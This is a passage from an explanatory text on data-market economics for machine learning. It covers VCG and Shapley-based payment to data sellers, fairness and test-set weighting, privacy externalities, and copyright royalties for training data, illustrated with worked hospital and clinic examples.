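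The hospital can afford the VCG payments when the datasets are substitutes, but it may not be able to when they complement each other. Suppose the two clinics have costs of 30 and 50, and their data is worth 100 together but nothing separately. The purchase is worthwhile because the costs total only 80. But the VCG payment is 50 to the first clinic (100 minus the second's cost of 50) and 70 to the second (100 minus the first's cost of 30). These payments total 120, so the sale won't happen unless someone else contributes at least 20.

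If several buyers use the same data, Fan and colleagues divide each seller's payment among them in proportion to what each buyer would lose without that seller. They prove that no buyer pays more than it gains as long as the datasets have diminishing returns. They have no such rule for complementary data.

#### When the buyer's value is private too

All of this assumes that the platform knows how much each possible purchase would improve the buyer's model and what the improvement is worth. The problem becomes harder if the buyer has to report this. Suppose the first clinic is the only seller, and the platform sets a price between the clinic's cost of 30 and the hospital's value of 100. *SBBA* (2016) explains that in sales like this, the seller can push the price up by claiming a higher cost, and the buyer can push it down by claiming a lower value.

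VCG payments make both sides honest by charging the hospital 30 and paying the clinic 100, which leaves a gap of 70. Competition between sellers narrows the gap. With the second clinic in the market, the hospital still pays 30, but the first clinic gets only 50.

In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no design can avoid this problem. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) states that the result holds when one buyer and one seller have independent private values whose possible ranges overlap. No rule can then complete every worthwhile sale while also making honesty the best strategy, keeping both sides willing to take part and needing no outside subsidy. Fan and colleagues prove a similar result for data markets.

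A platform without a subsidy therefore has to give up some worthwhile sales. It could fix a price of 60 in advance, which neither side can influence. The hospital and the first clinic would both accept, but a hospital that valued the data at 55 would not buy it, even though it costs only 30 to supply. In markets with many buyers and sellers, Preston McAfee's 1992 rule does much better. If necessary, it cancels the least valuable sale and uses its bids to set prices for the others, so the market loses at most that one sale. But the rule is for interchangeable goods that each go to one buyer, and Fan and colleagues leave open whether a similar rule could work for data.

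#### Measuring the buyer's gain

Even if the buyer is honest, the platform has to estimate the gain from collections of data it will never buy. For language models, Fan and colleagues suggest training a small model on different mixtures and fitting a formula that uses each seller's share of the data to predict the model's error. They illustrated this with randomly chosen values for the formula, so they haven't shown how accurate it would be for real sellers.

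Under VCG and Myerson payments, sellers do best by reporting their costs honestly even if the platform's estimate of the data's value is wrong, provided their reports can't affect that estimate. The buyer bears the loss if the estimate is too high. If the two clinics' datasets are worth 100 on the platform's test cases but only 40 on the patients the hospital will treat next year, the hospital still pays 50 and loses 10, even though everyone told the truth.

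## Is pay by measured contribution fair?

A payment rule can make honesty the best strategy and still divide the money in a way many people would call unfair. Fair pay for data can mean at least four things: that equal contributions earn equal pay, that pay covers the cost and effort of supplying the data, that sellers get a reasonable share of the buyer's profit, or that the people whose records make up the data consent to its use and are compensated for the privacy they lose.

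These ideas can conflict in a single sale. In an earlier example, the hospital paid $157,500 for a gain worth $315,000, and each of the three clinics got $52,500. Clinics A and B supplied equivalent images and earned the same, which is fair by the first idea. But if B had spent $70,000 on labelling, it would have lost $17,500. The hospital kept half the gain, which the clinics might consider too much. The patients whose X-rays were sold got nothing, and perhaps nobody asked their permission.

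The Shapley axioms express only the idea of equal pay for equal contribution. Symmetry and the null player axiom tie a dataset's value to how much it helps. Efficiency makes the sellers' shares add up to the total payment, but it doesn't determine whether the buyer pays a tenth of its gain or nearly all of it. The utility function leaves out costs and consent, so they can't affect the result.

There is still a good case for paying by contribution. A famous hospital and an unknown clinic earn the same if their images help equally, so neither gains from having better lawyers. Under the big licences, by contrast, the people who wrote the data can get nothing. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note, for example, that Reddit's users and the academic publisher Wiley's researchers got no share of the money for what they wrote. Paying by contribution also rewards sellers for collecting what others lack.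 Clinic C earns as much as A because nobody else has its kind of patient, even though A's images help more on their own.

Ghorbani and Zou call their axioms "a reasonable starting point" and accept that they may not suit every use. They also acknowledge that their method leaves out privacy and people's personal ties to their data.

### Choosing the test cases means choosing whom to pay

Suppose dataset R improves accuracy by 20 points for a group that makes up 2% of the test cases, and dataset M improves it by 1 point for the other 98%. If the two don't overlap, R's value is 0.02 × 20 = 0.40 points and M's is 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 points. Changing the mix of test cases changes only the weights, by the linearity rule, but it has a large effect on pay.

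| Small group's share of test cases | Value of R | Value of M | R's share of the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.40 | 0.98 | 29% |
| 4.8% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% |
| 50% | 10 | 0.5 | 95% |

The mix also affects what the hospital buys. If a point is worth $30,000 and each dataset costs $20,000, the hospital will buy M, which is worth $29,400, and turn down R, which is worth $12,000. The model then stays 20 points less accurate for the small group than it could be. If R's records come from members of that group, they miss out on both the better model and the money. R's value is also less certain because, with 1,000 test cases, it depends on 20 people. A gain of 20 points means four more correct diagnoses among them, so two fewer would halve R's pay.

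Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, found that data from rare groups had lower values in some real datasets. In a collection of climate simulations, 91.3% of which ran without crashing, the crashed runs had lower Shapley values. In a survey about contraception, the records of women with many children, a small group, often had lower values too. The pattern varied with the dataset and the valuation formula, so a rare group's data doesn't always get a lower value.

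#### Who should choose the mix?

A buyer that pays for better results on its own patients has a good reason to weight each patient group by its share of those patients. But an average over patients treats every error as equally bad, and a missed diagnosis may do more harm in a smaller group. A public hospital may also have a duty to serve every group well, and its patients may have nowhere else to go. In that case, a regulator or a panel that includes patients has a better claim to set the weights than the purchasing department. A platform that uses one standard test set sets these weights for every buyer and seller, probably without meaning to.

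One remedy is to give groups explicit weights. *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (2023) values each training record by how it affects accuracy for different groups, such as men and women. *Fairness-Aware Data Valuation for Supervised Learning* (2023) combines performance and fairness in a single utility function.

The values of R and M depend on how the score defines fairness. Suppose the model starts out 60% accurate for the small group and 90% accurate for everyone else, and the score is overall accuracy minus λ times the gap between the groups. R narrows the gap by 20 points and M widens it by 1, so R's value is 0.40 + 20λ and M's is 0.98 − λ. R's value exceeds M's once λ is above about 0.03. If λ is above 0.98, M's value is negative even though M harms nobody. A weighted average of the two groups' accuracies avoids this problem.

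A buyer could instead use several test sets and assign part of the budget to each. If the hospital divides $90,000 according to the values for its ordinary mix and $10,000 according to the values for the small group alone, R gets about $36,000 of the $100,000 instead of $29,000. Splitting the budget this way makes the hospital's priorities visible, so others can dispute them.

Minimum payments protect a seller from a bad choice of test cases only if the buyer still buys the data. A minimum of $20,000 for R doesn't help its owner if the hospital values R at $12,000 and is free to refuse.

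### Minimum pay for interchangeable sellers

*Fair Revenue Distribution in Data Markets* (Joseph, Song and Chaudhury, 2026), a short paper at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, builds minimum payments into the platform's decision about which datasets to use. It starts from a gap in the usual rule, the Shapley value, which divides money among the sellers whose data the platform uses but doesn't determine which sellers to choose when several choices are equally profitable.

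Suppose two hospitals would each pay $100,000 for images from either clinic A or clinic B, and neither needs both. The platform earns $200,000 whether it supplies A's images to both hospitals or A's to one and B's to the other. B gets nothing under the first arrangement, but each clinic gets $100,000 under the second. Joseph and colleagues propose that the platform maximise revenue while paying every seller at least a set minimum. If that minimum is $50,000, only the second arrangement is acceptable.

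They prove that finding the best arrangement is NP-hard, even with one type of buyer and the same minimum for every seller. When datasets have diminishing returns, a faster method guarantees each seller its minimum divided by a factor that grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of sellers. The platform's revenue may fall short of the best possible by the same factor. With 100 sellers the logarithm is about 4.6, so in the worst case a minimum of $10,000 could shrink to about $2,200. The true guarantee may be weaker because the formula leaves out other factors.

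The method also takes the minimums as given. They could be based on the sellers' costs, which would bring in the second idea of fairness, but sellers would then have a reason to exaggerate those costs. Joseph and colleagues leave to future work both this problem and how much the minimums would reduce revenue.

### Plentiful data and harmful data

A seller's pay can fall without any change in its data. If only A and C are selling, A's Shapley value is 9 points. When B arrives with equivalent images, A's value drops to 4.67. If a thousand clinics had equivalent images that together added 10 points, each would be due a hundredth of a point, or $300 at $30,000 a point. That payment is consistent with equal pay for equal contribution, because the hospital could replace any one of the clinics. But if preparing the images costs each clinic $1,000, the payment is unfair by the second idea, and most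 clinics will probably stop supplying data.

People often respond to low pay by joining together, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that new "data unions" are trying collective bargaining. A union doesn't automatically earn more under the Shapley formula. If A and B sell as one, their value is 9 points, the average of the 10 they add before C arrives and the 8 they add after. If they sell separately, their values together come to 9.33. Under leave-one-out payments, forming a union would raise their value from 0 to 8 points. To earn more under Shapley payments, a union would have to bargain for a larger total from the buyer, which is the third idea of fairness.

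A seller's measured contribution can also be negative. Suppose three sellers have values of 8, 8 and −2, and the buyer pays $10,000 a point for the total gain of 14. The formula gives the first two $80,000 each and charges the third $20,000 for having supplied data. In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) set negative values to zero and rescale the rest. The first two sellers then get $70,000 each, so they cover the loss caused by the third seller's data.

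Charging the third seller seems reasonable if it was careless or dishonest, but harsh if its data is accurate and comes from the wrong population, as may have happened with the Nottingham patients in UK Biobank. Those patients gave up as much time and privacy as patients at other centres. A flat fee for taking part, with a bonus for measured contribution, would recognise this, and a platform could still exclude data that makes the model worse.

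### Can sellers check the calculation?

To verify its pay, a clinic would need the other clinics' images, the test cases, the training program and enough computing power to run it many times. It usually has none of these. Small technical choices can also change the result.

Naggita and LaChance deleted some entries from nine tables of data, filled the gaps in 12 standard ways and recalculated the values. In one comparison, two ways of handling the gaps gave rankings with a Kendall correlation of 0.32, which means they agreed on the order of about 66% of pairs. The researchers call the changes in ranking statistically significant, but their test only shows that the rankings are related, not that they differ more than two runs of the same procedure would. Whether the differences come from the method or from chance, a seller's pay would depend partly on something unrelated to its data, and a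 buyer who controls the program could pick the method that lowers the bill. Shen, Yang and Liu add that values can shift with how many test cases lie near the line between two diagnoses, even if the cases come from the right population.

Naggita and LaChance propose that every valuation come with a "DValCard", a short document describing the data, the preparation steps, the formula, the test cases and the results. Their sample card covers 1,600 records of handwritten digits. It lists a calculation time of about 24 hours on a laptop and includes a warning that the values worked badly for choosing which records to keep.

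Sellers can read on a card what the platform claims to have done, but someone still has to check the numbers. Full disclosure also conflicts with keeping the test cases secret. The platform could publish a cryptographic commitment to the test cases before the sale and reveal them after payment, or let an independent auditor repeat the calculation. Naggita and LaChance would rather set prices for some markets in advance, without reference to any model's performance. That would be easier to check, but it gives up equal pay for equal contribution.

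### What one person's data reveals about another

The fourth idea, consent with compensation for lost privacy, is hard to satisfy even if every seller freely agrees to a price. A genetic test reveals something about the person's relatives, and a person's shopping may help a company predict a neighbour's. In *Too Much Data* (2022), Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues show that such indirect disclosure can push the price of data below the harm its use causes.

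In their model, a platform buys records to predict a characteristic of each person, and each person loses privacy in proportion to how much the prediction improves. Suppose complete knowledge of a person is worth $100 to the platform and costs that person $120 in lost privacy. Each record is noisy and reveals half of what there is to know. If only one person sells, the platform has to pay $60.

Now suppose two people's characteristics have a correlation of 0.9. Once the first sells, the platform knows about 40% of what there is to know about the second, who has lost $49 without selling anything. The second person's own record would reveal only another 22%, so the platform can buy it for $27. The same reasoning applies to the first person, so the platform gets both records for $53, less than it would pay for one alone.

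Each person loses $75 of privacy and receives $27. The platform gains $72, the two people lose $97 between them, and all three together are $25 worse off than if the market had not existed. Each person accepted the price only because they expected the other to sell. If they had agreed to refuse, neither would have wanted to break the agreement for $27.

The general formula for the price is

price = value of privacy × extra information revealed by the person's own record

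and the extra information shrinks as more people sell. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the market works well if everyone who values their privacy more than the platform values the information is unlike all the other users. If such people resemble others, the market can do more harm than good. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse.

The main version of the model assumes one platform that knows how much each person values privacy and makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. It also assumes that distributions are bell-shaped and that the platform can get people to coordinate on the outcome it prefers. The harm comes from predictions about particular people, so the result applies better to advertising profiles than to a pneumonia detector, which doesn't need to predict anything about the patients whose X-rays it was trained on.

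Taxes tailored to each person could correct the prices, but Acemoglu and colleagues consider them impractical. They suggest an intermediary that removes from each person's data the part that reveals information about others. This might also remove some of the information useful for training, because models depend on patterns that people share.

#### When more sellers means less pay

*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) studies a similar problem in which the harm comes from prices. A single intermediary buys data about what consumers would pay for a product and sells it to the producer, who uses it to set prices. Consumers also see the data and may learn from it how much they would like the product.

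The intermediary pays each consumer only for what their data adds to everyone else's. Bergemann and colleagues prove that as the number of consumers grows, the payment to each one falls to zero and the total stays below a fixed limit, while the intermediary's revenue keeps growing. If the limit were $1,000, a million consumers would get at most a tenth of a cent each. The proof assumes that errors in the consumers' data are independent and that the intermediary collects the data anonymously, which is its most profitable choice. If the data identified each consumer, the payments would not fall to zero, because each person's tastes differ partly from everyone else's.

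The effect on others can also be positive. Bergemann and colleagues give the example of patients who need different treatments but share a mistaken view of the risks. Each patient could use the others' data to correct that mistake, but the intermediary may be unable to make a profit, in which case the exchange doesn't happen. Data about other people can therefore be traded too little as well as too much, and a Shapley value that measures only the buyer's gain doesn't reflect either problem.

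### Royalties for copyright holders

Writers, artists and musicians have a more direct claim to payment than most people whose data trains a model, because they own the copyright in their work and the model may compete with them. Wang, Deng and colleagues propose a royalty for each image or text that a model generates, divided among copyright owners in proportion to their Shapley values. Their utility function for a set of works is the logarithm of the probability that a model trained on those works would generate the same output.

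Wang and colleagues tested their method of dividing royalties with paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. The artist whose style the output resembled got the largest share, and when a request mixed styles, the credit was divided among the artists. A test with company logos was less reassuring. When they asked for a Coca-Cola or DHL logo, the four copyright owners, Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google, got nearly equal shares. They consider this sensible when no owner's data is relevant. But because the shares always add up to 100%, the owners would be paid the whole royalty for an image to which they had contributed almost nothing. A better rule would reduce the total royalty when the owners' combined contribution is small.

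The developer also needs a share. Wang and colleagues suggest adding the developer to the game as a player without whom no model exists. For the three clinics, this would give the developer 63% of the gain. If 99 owners had interchangeable works, the developer would get 99% and the owners would divide the remaining 1%. The rule satisfies Shapley's axioms, but few authors would consider 1% a fair share of the profit.

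Wang and colleagues expect their method to work best with a few large owners, because a small owner's share would be tiny and noisy. That favours publishers and record labels over individual authors. They also acknowledge that owners could raise their shares by copying or splitting their works. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) found in *FU-AUTHOR* that a developer's ordinary training choices can also lower the share of pay that authors receive.

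#### A royalty or a fixed fee?

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, ask how much of a musician's pay should depend on a noisy measurement. They define its informativeness as the amount by which true contribution rises, on average, when the measured score rises by 1. Their recommended royalty rate is

royalty rate = informativeness ÷ aversion to risk

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100%. For a musician with a risk aversion of 2, the rate would be 40% if informativeness were 0.8, but only 5% if it were 0.1. A fixed fee makes up the rest of the pay.

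Researchers compared estimated contributions with the effect of removing a whole catalogue and retraining. For a model that generates audio from 22 catalogues, nearly all the creators would be better off with a fixed fee. With one standard method, six creators' scores moved in the opposite direction to their true contribution. Two methods could rank creators similarly and still give scores that differed by orders of magnitude, which would matter if the scores determined musicians' pay.

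The formula assumes that matching pay to contribution is worthwhile in itself. Zhang and colleagues prove that a platform seeking only profit would always choose a fixed fee, since risk-averse musicians want extra pay to accept an uncertain royalty. The fee then depends on what a musician could earn without the platform. In their model, those earnings fall as AI-generated music improves and takes listeners away, so a musician's work could help lower the fee for the next licence.

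The creators' bargaining position therefore matters as much as the accuracy of the measurement. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that creators help decide how developers credit and reward their work, through collective action and new laws. It argues that such credit could encourage people to write what readers want to know instead of clickbait that earns advertising money. Creators could then agree to a fixed fee, equal shares or a minimum income, even where measured contribution would divide the money differently.
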